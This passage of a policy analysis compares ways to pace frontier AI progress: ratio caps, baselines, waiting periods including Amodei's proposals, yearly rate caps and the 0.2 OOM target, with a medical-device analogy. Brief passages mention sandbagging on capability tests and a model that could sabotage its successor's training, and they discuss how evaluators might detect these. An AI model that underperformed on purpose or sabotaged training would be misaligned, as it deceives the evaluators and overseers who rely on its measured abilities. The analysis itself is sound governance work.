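Heim and Koessler think regulators should count only the main training run. They argue that the known relationships between compute and performance describe that run, that fine-tuning adds little to the total, and that developers fine-tune a model too often to measure it again each time. These are good reasons when the threshold only identifies models that deserve a closer look, because missing 1 per cent of the compute rarely changes which models it identifies. They are much weaker for a ratio cap. If 1 per cent more compute can give a gain worth 5x, a regulator who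 leaves it out is not measuring what the cap is meant to limit.

Both laws determine which developers have duties. In California, a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must report on its models, and a large developer must also publish its safety framework. Either may still train its next model with 10^29 operations.

### Measuring from the last model or from a fixed one

A chained baseline compares each model with its immediate predecessor, while a fixed baseline compares every model with the same reference model. If a fixed baseline limits models to 4x the reference, a company reaches the limit after one 4x step, two doublings or eight steps of 1.19x, so it can't get more total growth by splitting a large step into smaller ones.

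Under a fixed baseline, a company can still take a large step by using its whole allowance at once. Growth must also stop once a model reaches the limit, until the regulator raises the multiple or chooses a newer reference model. If the regulator adopts the newest model as the reference every year, the baseline is again chained, with one link a year.

Measurement errors also compound on a chained baseline but not on a fixed one. Suppose a company's tests understate every gain by a factor of 1.2. Under a 2x cap, a model that appears to double effective compute really raises it 2.4x. After ten such steps on a chained baseline, measured growth is 1,024x but true growth is about 6,340x, which is higher by a factor of 1.2^10, or about 6.2. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth model needs only one comparison, so the same error understates total growth by a factor of only 1.2.

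| Steps | Chained, every gain understated by 1.2 | Chained, errors of 1.2 in random directions | Fixed baseline, one error of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2x | 1.2x | 1.2x |
| 5 | 2.5x | about 1.5x | 1.2x |
| 10 | 6.2x | about 1.8x | 1.2x |
| 20 | 38x | about 2.3x | 1.2x |

Random errors partly cancel, so their typical total, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows with the square root of the number of steps. Errors in the same direction are more dangerous because they don't cancel, and a cap makes them more likely. With each new model, a developer near the limit has a reason to choose the test that shows the smallest gain.

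Errors accumulate along a chain when the developer measures each gain separately, as it must when it compares a new training method with the previous one. Steps in raw compute are instead calculated from each model's own total. If a company reports 10 per cent too little compute for one model, that model's step looks too small, but the next step looks too large by the same factor. Multiplying all the steps together leaves only the errors in the first and last totals.

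The cancellation works only if the company has to keep the figure it first reported. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported value. Under a 2x cap on raw compute with the same tolerance, a company could report a new model at the low end of the permitted range, then re-estimate it at the high end when it becomes the baseline for its successor. Together, these choices would raise the permitted step by a factor of 1.3/0.7, or 1.86, so the true step could reach 3.7x with each new model. A regulator can prevent this by recording one figure for each model and using it in both comparisons.

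A single comparison across ten generations is probably less accurate than a comparison between neighbours, although the case for a fixed baseline assumes they are equally accurate. The newest model may answer every question in a test that was hard for the reference model, and the benefit of a new method can depend on the scale at which researchers measure it, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the Transformer. If each of ten chained comparisons is off by a factor of 1.2 in the same direction, a fixed baseline is still better as long as its single error is smaller than 6.2x. If the chained errors are random, the single error has to be smaller than about 1.8x.

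A regulator can use both measurements and compare them. Suppose ten certified steps multiply to 1,000x, while a direct comparison with the reference model gives 5,000x. The mismatch is a reason to look for a bias, though it does not prove that the company understated its gains. Developers would have to keep old models and training methods in working order to make this check possible.

### Drift in medical devices

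American regulation of medical devices is a documented case of what can go wrong when regulators judge each product by its predecessor. Under a procedure called 510(k), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can clear a new device if the manufacturer shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* explains that the older device, called the predicate, may itself have reached the market this way.

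*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) uses FDA documents to trace the predicates of one such device, DePuy's ASR XL hip implant, which the FDA cleared in July 2008 without a clinical study. Its ancestry goes back more than five decades through 95 different devices, including 52 versions of the hip socket component. Many of these predicates had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and surgeons had stopped using some of them because they performed badly.

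The Australian joint registry reported in September 2008 that patients with the ASR XL hip implant needed repeat surgery unusually often. In 2010 the registry for England and Wales reported a repeat-surgery rate of about 13 per cent after five years, more than four times the figure for all hip replacements. DePuy withdrew the implant worldwide that year. Ardaugh and colleagues point out that a finding of equivalence shows only that a device is no less safe or effective than its predicate. They argue, in a passage quoted by RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, that a clinical trial might have revealed the problem, which was visible in the Australian data after nine months.

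Long ancestries are common. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* covers 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The typical mesh cited a single predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations, and one mesh had 165 ancestors. The true numbers are higher, because the records for many older devices do not name their predicates. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* reports that loose definitions of intended use have let manufacturers get greatly altered or even novel devices cleared as equivalent to established ones.

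The analogy with AI is imperfect. The hip implant is an extreme case that researchers studied because it failed, so it can't be used to estimate how often long chains of predicates lead to harm. Comparing devices was also partly a matter of judgment, and a device could borrow features from several predicates at once. A ratio cap would use a number and openly permit growth, so a large total increase after many steps would be the expected result of the rule.

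The more important difference is that the FDA accepted similarity in place of a clinical study, whereas a ratio cap can be combined with full safety tests of every model, which would avoid the mistake made with the hip implant. A developer would repeat that mistake by skipping tests of the tenth model because it is only slightly stronger than the ninth, particularly if the ninth went untested for the same reason. Absolute standards can be weak too. Redberg warned in a 2013 article from UCSF, her university, that even the FDA's stricter approval process does not always require randomised trials.

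### Whose last model counts

If several companies are developing models, the regulator must also decide whether to measure each developer's step from its own previous model or from the best model anyone has made.

Three equally advanced companies might each release a model every six months, with their releases two months apart. If each release may double the capability of the best existing model from any company, the six releases in a year permit 64x growth. A single company on the same schedule could reach only 4x. Each of the three companies' new models may also be 8x beyond that company's last one, because its two competitors have raised the baseline. The company's experience with its old model is then a poor guide to the new one, even though every release stayed within the 2x cap.

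More developers make the cap looser still. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models would have at least a tenth of the training compute of the largest run to date. Extrapolating from 2017 to 2023 trends, they predicted a median of 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028, with a range of 6 to 35. They were studying thresholds for oversight and did not propose a cap. But if 14 models a year each doubled the best existing one, the cap would allow about 16,000x growth a year, too much to restrain any developer.

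If the baseline is each company's own last model, the number of companies no longer affects how fast the frontier can grow. In the example, the frontier can grow at most 4x a year because no company can double more than twice in that time. This rule puts companies that are behind at a disadvantage. A company that starts 16x below the leader needs four steps, or two years, to reach the leader's present level, and by then the leader may have grown 16x too. The rule would protect today's leading companies from competition for as long as they used their full allowance.

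A mixed rule avoids most of these problems. Each company may build a model up to twice as capable as its own last one or as capable as the best existing one, whichever is higher. A company whose last model is less than half as capable as the leader's can catch up in one step, but it cannot pass the leader until its next model.

| Baseline under a 2x cap | Permitted growth of the frontier per year | Company that starts 16x behind |
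|---|---|---|
| Best existing model | 64x | May overtake the leader in one step |
| Company's own last model | 4x | Stays behind if the leader uses its full allowance |
| Own last model, with catching up allowed | 4x | May draw level in one step |

A company that catches up to the leader still makes a large jump. The leader has already had the chance to test a model of similar strength, but those results help only if the leader shares them. The regulator must also compare effective compute across companies that keep their training methods secret from each other.

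A new company has no earlier model to measure from. If a rule based on each company's own models exempted first models, an established developer could escape the cap by founding a subsidiary. SB 53 deals with a related problem by combining affiliated companies' revenue when it determines who is a large developer, and a ratio cap would likewise need to treat their models as one family. Under the mixed rule, a true newcomer could match the best existing model with its first release.

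## Minimum waiting times between models

A required waiting time supplies the calendar limit that a ratio cap lacks. If a law requires at least d days between one generation and the next, a company can complete at most 365/d steps a year on average. Combined with a ratio cap of r, this limits yearly growth to:

r^(365/d)

With 4x steps every 90 days, a company completes 4.06 steps a year and may grow up to 4^4.06, or about 280x. With 4x steps every 60 days, it completes 6.08 steps a year and may grow up to about 4,600x. Neither limit would slow a company growing at the earlier trend of 15x a year or the recent pace of roughly 170x.

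If growth is limited to a factor of G per year and models come d days apart, each model may have at most r = G^(d/365) times its predecessor's effective compute. For a limit of 12x a year, r is 1.85 if models come every 90 days and 1.5 if they come every 60.

| Minimum interval | Yearly growth with 4x steps | Largest step for 12x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | about 21 million x | 1.23x |
| 60 days | about 4,600x | 1.50x |
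| 90 days | about 280x | 1.85x |
| 180 days | about 17x | 3.4x |
| 365 days | 4x | 12x |

These are long-run averages. A company that finishes models on days 1, 91, 181, 271 and 361 takes five steps in one year, so 4x steps would allow 1,024x growth. To limit growth to 12x in every twelve-month period, the regulator would have to assume five steps and cap each at 1.64x. Steps this small would again be hard to measure.

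### Waiting without a limit on step size

A minimum interval on its own limits how many models a company can make in a year, but the company may still put as much progress into each one as its chips and methods allow.

If hardware and methods keep improving at 15x a year while the company waits, making a model every 90 days produces steps of about 2x between models, compared with 15x for one model a year and 225x for one every two years. Total growth over the two years is about the same in all three cases. At 170x a year, even a 90-day interval produces steps of about 3.5x.

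A long interval may also slow progress itself, because researchers learn from each finished model and use it in their work. How much it slows progress depends on what the rule forbids during the wait.

### What a wait can block

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) points out that a wait can block the training of the next model, the release of the new one, or its use inside the company. These three kinds of wait have quite different effects.

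A required wait before training spaces out the models themselves, so it can turn a cap on growth per generation into a cap on growth per unit of time. The resulting limit depends on when the wait starts. Suppose a training run takes 90 days and the law requires a 90-day wait. If the wait starts when the previous run ends, models come at least 180 days apart, and a cap of 4x per generation allows growth of about 17x a year. If it starts when the previous run begins, models can come every 90 days, and the same cap allows about 280x a year.

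According to annawang, minimum waiting times have two drawbacks. If every saved copy of a model triggers a wait, developers have a reason to test fewer copies. Researchers would also keep finding better methods during the wait, and could then use them all at once when training resumed. This is a form of compute overhang, in which methods or hardware accumulate unused under a limit and allow a sudden jump in capability when the limit ends.

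A wait before release delays each model but doesn't reduce the number of models. If a company finishes a model every 45 days and must hold each for 90 days, it still releases one every 45 days, with two in the queue at any time. The company can use its newest models privately during the wait, so the wait widens the gap between what the company has and what outsiders have seen.

Requiring a wait before a new model may help build its successor limits the speed of the feedback loop in AI research. During the wait, the company can keep training and releasing models, but its researchers must use older ones as assistants. With a 90-day wait, a chain in which each model helps build the next can grow by at most four models a year, however fast the work goes. A 60-day wait allows six, and a 14-day wait allows 26.

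| Wait before | Clock may start at | What it bounds | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the next model | Start or end of the previous run | Number of models a year | Size of each step |
| Release | End of training | How soon the public gets a finished model | Number of models, step size, private use |
| Use in AI research | End of training | How soon a model can help build its successor | Number of models and releases, step size |

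The "end of training" is open to dispute because developers save checkpoints during a run and fine-tune models afterward. If the waiting period started at the first checkpoint of a three-month run, a 60-day wait would end before the run did. The rule annawang prefers ties the waiting period to one exact version of the model. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of that version's weights, with an auditor, and may use the version only for safety testing until the period ends. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, since some problems take longer to find, such as those that arise when many agents work together or a model works on one task for a long time.

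A wait can also end when the developer meets a condition, rather than on a set date. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Such a condition could delay a dangerous model for years, but it doesn't guarantee a minimum interval, because a developer who meets it quickly need not wait at all.

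### Amodei's proposal

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced delays of all three kinds at Anthropic and proposed that Congress make one of them law.

Anthropic moved pretraining of its next model, the long first stage of training, from November to January at the earliest. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, Amodei said that no safety or security incident caused this delay of at least six weeks, and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect misuse.

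The third delay is Anthropic's commitment to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026) quotes the commitment in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Amodei describes it as an experiment and a first small step. Work on safety and security is exempt, so Anthropic's alignment researchers, who try to make models behave as intended, can use a new model from the first day.

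Amodei suggests that the law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. The wait would apply to frontier models with "significantly greater capabilities" and forbid using them to improve the capabilities of later frontier models.

Amodei sees recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree. In the passage Häggström quotes, he notes that AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human involvement or understanding. Amodei thinks AI may become capable of this soon and that no company should do it. He uses the waiting period to draw a line between these extremes. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan site's account of the essay, reports that he compares the waiting period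 to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it slows the loop and gives people time to study a model before it helps build another. Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The proposed wait restricts only how a company uses a new model in research. It does not limit how far one model may exceed the last or how often a company trains or releases models. The figures of 280x and 4,600x a year therefore do not describe Amodei's proposal, even if Congress added a 4x ratio cap to it. A company could still use its staff and older models to finish a new model every month, each 4x beyond the last.

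The wait would still prevent the runaway series described earlier, in which infinitely many generations fit into 18 months. If cycles shrink as before but work on each generation can begin only once the newest model is allowed to help, five generations fit into 18 months with a 14-day wait, and only two with a 60-day or 90-day wait. In practice, companies would lose less time, because people and older models would keep working during the wait.

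The phrase "significantly greater" again requires a choice of baseline. Suppose the law defined it as a doubling of effective compute, and a company increased its model's effective compute 1.5x every month. If the regulator compared each version with its immediate predecessor, no version would have to wait. annawang proposes comparing each version with the last model to complete its wait. The second monthly improvement would then have to wait, because it would have 2.25x the baseline's effective compute.

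### The nine-month rule

AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published a stricter version in August 2026, the week after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use AI in their research only if it finished training at least a set number of months earlier, tentatively nine. The restriction covers research that AI assists as well as research it conducts alone.

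A rule of this kind forces researchers to use assistants that are behind the frontier, and the gap is larger when the frontier moves faster. If effective compute grows 15x a year, a nine-month-old model has about 1/8 of the effective compute of the newest one. At 170x a year, it has about 1/47. Under Anthropic's 14-day wait, the gap between the newest model and the newest one researchers can use is only a factor of 1.1 at the slower rate and 1.2 at the faster rate.

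The nine-month rule slows progress most when progress is fastest, which AI Futures Project counts in its favour. The group also hopes that people who doubt self-improvement will be rapid might accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little. In the group's modelling, the rule allows faster progress than limits on research compute do at lower capability levels, and slower progress at higher levels, where the danger is greater.

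The rule also delays the point at which a model capable of sabotage could pass its own goals to its successor, because the model would have to take part in the successor's training to do so. Companies would also probably release their models to the public before using them in their own research. Unlike a wait before release, this would give outsiders months to discover a model's abilities and faults before it helped to build anything.

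### How much time a wait would buy

The effect of a wait on AI progress depends on how much of the research AI does. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated this effect using the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. He assumed that a 60-to-90-day wait took effect in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement, which he calls generous. Such a wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about 2 months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay these milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

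A wait delays the first milestone by roughly its own length and the second by up to twice its length. If the 60-to-90-day results scaled in proportion, a nine-month rule would delay the first milestone by about 7 months and the second by 13 to 18 months. This is only a rough extrapolation, and the original estimates are medians of very wide distributions from a model with many contestable assumptions.

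The pretraining delay has a much smaller projected effect. It lasts at least six weeks, but under the same model it would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland suspects the true figure is slightly higher.

He supports waiting periods but wants longer ones. He thinks making superintelligent AI safe will take many years of slower progress, so he would stop capabilities research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Häggström criticizes the 14-day wait more strongly. He calculates that if six more generations separate today's models from one that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 6 × 14 = 84 days. This is about three times Lifland's four weeks, partly because Häggström assumes that no progress happens during the waits. He calls his assumptions optimistic because it may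 take fewer than six generations.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but will not adopt it alone. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever its rivals do. Amodei replies partly that even a short wait stops a new model from starting on its successor at once, and The Straits Times adds that Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He also cites competition. Parekh notes that Amodei considers six weeks a lot in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Lifland's projections are right, a company that waited 60 to 90 days alone could lose much of a lead of a few months. That is a reason not to wait alone only if the company's lead makes the world safer, which Häggström disputes.

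### Exemptions and verification

Anthropic itself draws the distinction that its safety exemption depends on. The blog Tech Trenches argues that this makes the 14-day rule little more than a request, since Anthropic has promised neither an outside check on the 14 days nor a published log of which jobs used the new model.

The distinction is hard to draw even for an honest company. For example, using a model to find out why its predecessor ignored instructions is safety research, but a model that follows instructions better is also more useful for building the next one. AI Futures Project expects most research to mix the two and thinks a regulator would struggle to separate them. It would still prefer exemptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if companies exploited them. Safety researchers would then have to study today's risks with older tools.

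To enforce either rule, auditors must see what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. Amodei's legislative proposal would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which might let them inspect the records. thezvi supports the idea but finds that companies have not delivered the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets. Filing a hash with an auditor would establish when a version's waiting period began, but auditors would still need the company's usage logs to check whether anyone used that version too early.

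The pretraining delay is even harder to check. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. The company had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was delaying a pretraining run by more than a month. Because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, the blog accepts that Anthropic did change its schedule, but outsiders have only the company's word for the length of the delay.

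### Competitors abroad and the power of regulators

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. Freedom Bunker raises this objection and notes that those developers released new flagship models nearly every month in 2026. President Trump has also cited the risk that China catches up as a reason for lighter rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek report on the proposal. To address this, Amodei wants the United States to slow China by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment, cutting off remote access to data centres, and protecting model weights and research secrets from theft.

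AI Futures Project adds that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse methods to steal. This reply is less convincing if Chinese developers can advance the frontier themselves.

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland projects that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay progress by 3.5 to 5 months, which would use up about 30 to 80 per cent of that lead if Chinese progress did not slow. The nine-month rule would cause a delay of roughly 13 to 18 months, which is longer than the whole lead. thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei estimates and considers the objection manageable. Lifland shares the worry but concludes that a serious slowdown probably needs China's agreement, because no plausible lead is long enough for the years of slowdown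 he wants.

Some critics worry more about the regulator than about the models. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complains that Amodei discusses at length how to align AI but never how to align the officials who would control it, according to Freedom Bunker. Le Pogam also expects established companies to write the rules and shut out newcomers. Tech Trenches similarly argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests and a 90-day wait more easily than a small laboratory trying to reach the frontier. The proposed law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most small firms but not a challenger about to catch up.

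Le Pogam's complaint applies mainly to another part of the proposal, which would let the government block the training or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid contested judgments while the science of risk assessment is so immature. Even so, Lifland would rather give the power to government than trust companies to weigh the public's risks against their own profits. A fixed waiting period requires less judgment than a power to block models, but under Amodei's version officials would still decide which models are significantly more capable and how far to extend the wait.

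## Caps on growth per year

Ratio caps and waiting times both oblige officials to decide which models count as new. A rate cap needs no such decision, because it limits how far the best model may have advanced by a given date. If E(t) is the effective compute of the best model t years after the start, and g is the growth allowed per year, the simplest version is:

E(t) ≤ E(0) × g^t

With a yearly cap of g = 3, the best model may have 3x the starting effective compute after one year, 9x after two and 27x after three. A company can reach 3x with a single model or with twelve models that each add about 10 per cent. Halving the cycle time squares the permitted yearly growth under a ratio cap, but doesn't change it under a yearly cap. It also doesn't matter whether a checkpoint or a fine-tuned version counts as a separate model, since every version has to stay below the same limit.

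The limit can also apply to all companies at once. Three companies then can't stagger their releases and overtake one another to increase the total growth allowed, as they can when each measures its next step from the best existing model.

A rate cap slows progress more when progress would otherwise be faster. The Brussels think tank CFG estimates that compute and algorithms together improve AI by 12x to 15x a year. Under a cap of 3x a year, that much progress would take 2.3 to 2.5 years. A year's progress at the recent pace of roughly 170x a year would take 4.7 years.

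### Saving up unused growth

The formula above draws a line from a fixed start date. A regulator could instead use a rolling window, in which no model may exceed the best model of twelve months earlier by more than a factor of g:

E(t) ≤ g × E(t − 1)

The two versions have nearly the same effect on a company that always grows at the limit, but they differ for one that stops growing for a while and then wants to catch up.

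| Years without progress since the start | Largest jump under a fixed line, g = 3 | Largest jump under a rolling window, g = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3x | 3x |
| 2 | 9x | 3x |
| 3 | 27x | 3x |

Under the fixed line, unused growth stays available indefinitely. If the line rises threefold each year, a company that releases nothing for three years may then release a model 27 times beyond its last one and still comply. A rate cap therefore has the opposite weakness to a ratio cap, because it limits total growth over time but not the size of the jump from one model to the next.

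A rolling window lets a company save up at most one year's growth. It could make no progress for eleven months and grow the full 3x in the twelfth, but it could not repeat the jump a month later, because its next model would still be compared with the old one from twelve months earlier. A limit that reset every January would be weaker, because a company could grow 3x on 31 December and 3x again on 1 January, for a total of 9x in two days.

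Under a window, a company loses whatever growth it does not use. Suppose a developer finds a dangerous fault and stops for a year to fix it. A fixed line would let it make up the lost growth later, but a window would not. If each company measures from its own models, a rival that kept going will stay 3x ahead for as long as both grow at the limit. Companies would therefore have a reason to train up to the limit every year to protect next year's allowance. Measurement errors in the same direction also compound once a year under a window, because its baseline keeps moving.

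### Limiting the jump and the pace together

A rolling window also ties the largest jump to the yearly rate. A regulator who wanted to allow 12x a year, but no single jump above 2x, could not express that with a window. The remedy is to set two numbers. For any two dates, s and a later date t:

E(t) / E(s) ≤ b × g^(t − s)

When the two dates are close together, g^(t − s) is almost 1, so b acts as a ratio cap and keeps effective compute from suddenly rising by more than a factor of about b. Over long periods b matters little, and g acts as a rate cap that limits average growth to about a factor of g a year.

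With b = 2 and g = 3, a company that has been idle for three years may double its effective compute at once, whereas the fixed line would have allowed a 27x jump. It can double again once 3^(t − s) reaches 2, which takes 7.6 months. Splitting the jump into smaller steps doesn't help. Eight steps of 1.19x within a month would multiply to 4x, but the rule limits growth from the beginning of the month to the end to 2 × 3^(1/12), or about 2.2x.

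Network engineers limit internet traffic the same way, using a token bucket. The bucket gains tokens at a steady rate until it is full, and sending data uses them up. Someone who has sent nothing for a while can send a burst as large as the bucket and must then slow down to the refill rate. For AI, the tokens would be orders of magnitude (OOM). With b = 2 and g = 3, the bucket holds up to 0.30 OOM and gains 0.48 OOM a year.

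A company that starts with a full bucket can grow 6x in one year by using both the stored 2x and that year's 3x refill. Over ten years, the extra doubling raises average growth only from 3x to 3.2x a year. A regulator who finds even that increase too large can start every company with an empty bucket.

Like the window, the combined rule penalizes companies that pause, because a full bucket stops filling. A regulator could reduce this penalty by letting a company return to the fixed line gradually, for example in doublings at least 90 days apart. Recovering 27x would then take five steps and about a year. That is much faster than 3x a year, so the regulator would have to decide whether encouraging pauses justifies a year of rapid change afterwards.

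### The 0.2 OOM target

*The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, an essay from spring 2023, proposes that humanity keep the growth of AI training runs below a fixed 0.2 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year from 2020 to 2050, which is 58 per cent a year or a factor of 100 per decade. The number comes from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. The idea comes from the 2°C target in the Paris climate agreement, which gave governments and companies a common goal even though they disagreed about how to reach it. The essay deliberately offers no policy for enforcing the target and no single reason for adopting it, so that people with different reasons could support it.

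The compute used in training runs was growing by about 0.5 OOM a year at the time. Ten years of growth at that rate, a factor of 100,000, would have taken 25 years under the target of 0.2 OOM a year. At Epoch AI's newer estimate of 0.70 OOM a year, ten years of growth would take 35 years under the target.

The essay measures each model by its "effective training footprint", which is close to effective compute. The footprint starts with all the operations that went into training a model, including those for any earlier model it builds on. If a developer joins several models into one system, their footprints add up. As with effective compute, more efficient methods count as extra compute. The author expected to revise these rules and kept them out of the target's wording, much as a climate target can leave out how to measure temperature.

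The line starts from 10^24 FLOP, roughly the size of the largest training runs in 2022:

log10 E ≤ 24 + 0.2 × (year − 2022)

The author deliberately chose a start date in the past. If the line started from the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit could get one by stalling. With actual growth of 0.5 OOM a year and permitted growth of 0.2, each year of delay would raise the whole line by 0.3 OOM, doubling the limit for every later model.

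The past date puts existing models above the line. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. OpenAI would have had to wait six years, until late March 2029, for the line to reach that level. The author accepted that this meant a moratorium on anything beyond GPT-4, but thought little would be lost because an economy needs five to ten years to absorb a shock the size of ChatGPT.

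The line takes longer to reach later models. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which has a base-ten logarithm of 26.7. The line reaches it (26.7 − 24) / 0.2 = 13.5 years after the start of 2022, in mid-2035, ten years after xAI released it. This calculation counts only raw compute. If algorithmic efficiency has grown 3x a year since 2022, Grok 4's footprint is about 47 times larger and the date moves to late 2043.

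In raw compute, GPT-4 was about 16 times above the line when it came out, and Grok 4 was about 100 times above it. The slope stayed at 0.2, but the original anchor became much stricter as actual compute outgrew the line. If governments had started a line with the same slope at Grok 4 in mid-2025, every later limit would be about 100 times higher. The start date can therefore matter more than g during the first decade of a slow rate cap.

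Delaying an agreement loosens the limit if the start date is in the present, and lengthens the freeze if the date is in the past. In the second case, while compute grows 5x a year, every year of talks uses up three and a half years of permitted growth, so companies have more to lose from an agreement the longer they negotiate. Governments might avoid both problems by announcing the start date on the day talks begin and refusing to move it, though long talks would still lead to a freeze.

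Readers of the essay raised this problem early. One thought the limit should start from the present frontier, because otherwise every company without its own GPT-4 would have to accept second-class status until 2029. Another answered that nuclear non-proliferation worked even though it let the existing nuclear powers keep their weapons. The first reader replied that those powers could threaten holdouts with embargo or invasion, which OpenAI can't do, and that most of the countries outside the treaty built weapons anyway. The author responded to complaints about enforcement by saying that the essay proposes a target rather than a treaty. That is a fair response, but it leaves the problem of enforcement for others to solve.

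One reader objected to the exponential growth itself, arguing that climate targets do not allow a fixed amount of extra warming per decade and that a moratorium until researchers understand AI better might make more sense than automatic growth. Others feared a compute overhang if the limit rose more slowly than hardware improved. The target rises slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, but this comparison leaves out companies' growing spending on chips.

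### Choosing what to measure

All of these formulas assume that someone can measure E, and a rate cap is only as good as that measurement. Raw compute is the easiest quantity to check, but it misses gains in efficiency. Pilz, Heim and Brown point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that such gains let more developers reach a given level of performance and also let the leading developers reach higher levels.

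Effective compute includes those gains, but estimates of them are uncertain even for single inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* estimates an efficiency gain of about 2x from mixture of experts, a design in which a model has many specialised parts and uses only a few at a time. Its author considered raising this to 3x after a commenter pointed out refinements in a version by the Chinese company DeepSeek. Under a cap of 3x a year, a 2x gain would use 63 per cent of the year's allowance on a logarithmic scale, and a 3x gain would use all of it.

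One reader of the 0.2 OOM essay suggested limiting the yearly rise in the average score on a basket of benchmarks instead of limiting compute. Its author liked the idea and compared it to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation, whose contents change as people buy different things. The reader later noticed that companies would move into fields the basket did not cover. To address this, a new field could enter the basket at the level that existing general models reach in it.

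Percentage growth in a test score is a poor basis for a cap. A model that goes from 90 to 99 per cent correct raises its score by only 10 per cent, but makes 90 per cent fewer mistakes. A weak model that goes from 10 to 20 per cent doubles its score and still gets 80 per cent of the answers wrong. The cap would restrict the weak model far more.

AI Futures Project suggests using a single scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks and so is affected less when any one of them runs out of hard questions. The project would also include some private benchmarks to make the index harder to game, and let outside evaluators test models that companies have not released. On such a scale, a cap on how many times effective compute can multiply each year becomes a cap on how many points can be gained each year. Under the relationship Ho and colleagues found, a cap of 3x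 a year would allow a gain of about 0.19 points a year, so going from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 would take three years.

A disadvantage of an index is that evaluators can only score a model that already exists. A company can calculate a training run's compute before starting it, but would learn that it had broken a capability cap only after building the model. A company might also train a model to do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could usually catch this by training the model further on the tested tasks, which tends to bring out hidden ability, and by having AI auditors search the company's research for attempts to make the model underperform.

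For these reasons, the most workable design probably uses both measures. The 0.2 OOM essay tentatively suggests that regulators limit compute directly and adjust the limit based on the benchmark basket. AI Futures Project independently proposes a similar design, with limits on how much of its compute a company may spend on research. The government would tighten or loosen these limits as measured capabilities change.

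METR's measure, the length of task that a model can complete, would be the easiest for legislators to understand. A law could allow AI to go from one-day tasks to three-day tasks within a year, but no further. But Daniel Kokotajlo, the director of AI Futures Project, notes in the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that the test has run out of hard enough tasks. He also thinks task length may be growing faster than exponentially. If so, a cap of 3x a year on task length would allow less and less growth in effective compute as models improved.

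#### When a new method changes the scale

A more fundamental objection is that a new kind of AI could greatly increase capability while measured effective compute barely grew. Suppose researchers invent a method with which each doubling of compute improves a model as much as a 1,000x increase used to. A company that doubles its compute with this method might report 2x growth and stay within a 3x cap, even though its model improved as much as it would have with 1,000x more compute under the old methods.

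The reply is that the company used the wrong reference, and that the regulator should estimate effective compute again from the new model's results, measured against the old methods, which gives 1,000x. This fails if no amount of compute would let the old methods match the new model, because effective compute then has no finite value and the formula can't be applied. In that case the regulator would need to fall back on an index of capability, with an agreement made in advance that the index takes precedence.

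Re-estimating a method's value also takes time, because the value can change with scale and researchers have to test the method on models of several sizes. Until there is better evidence, a cautious regulator could count a new method at the high end of its estimated value. That would give the company a reason to pay for the experiments.

#### Pace and risk

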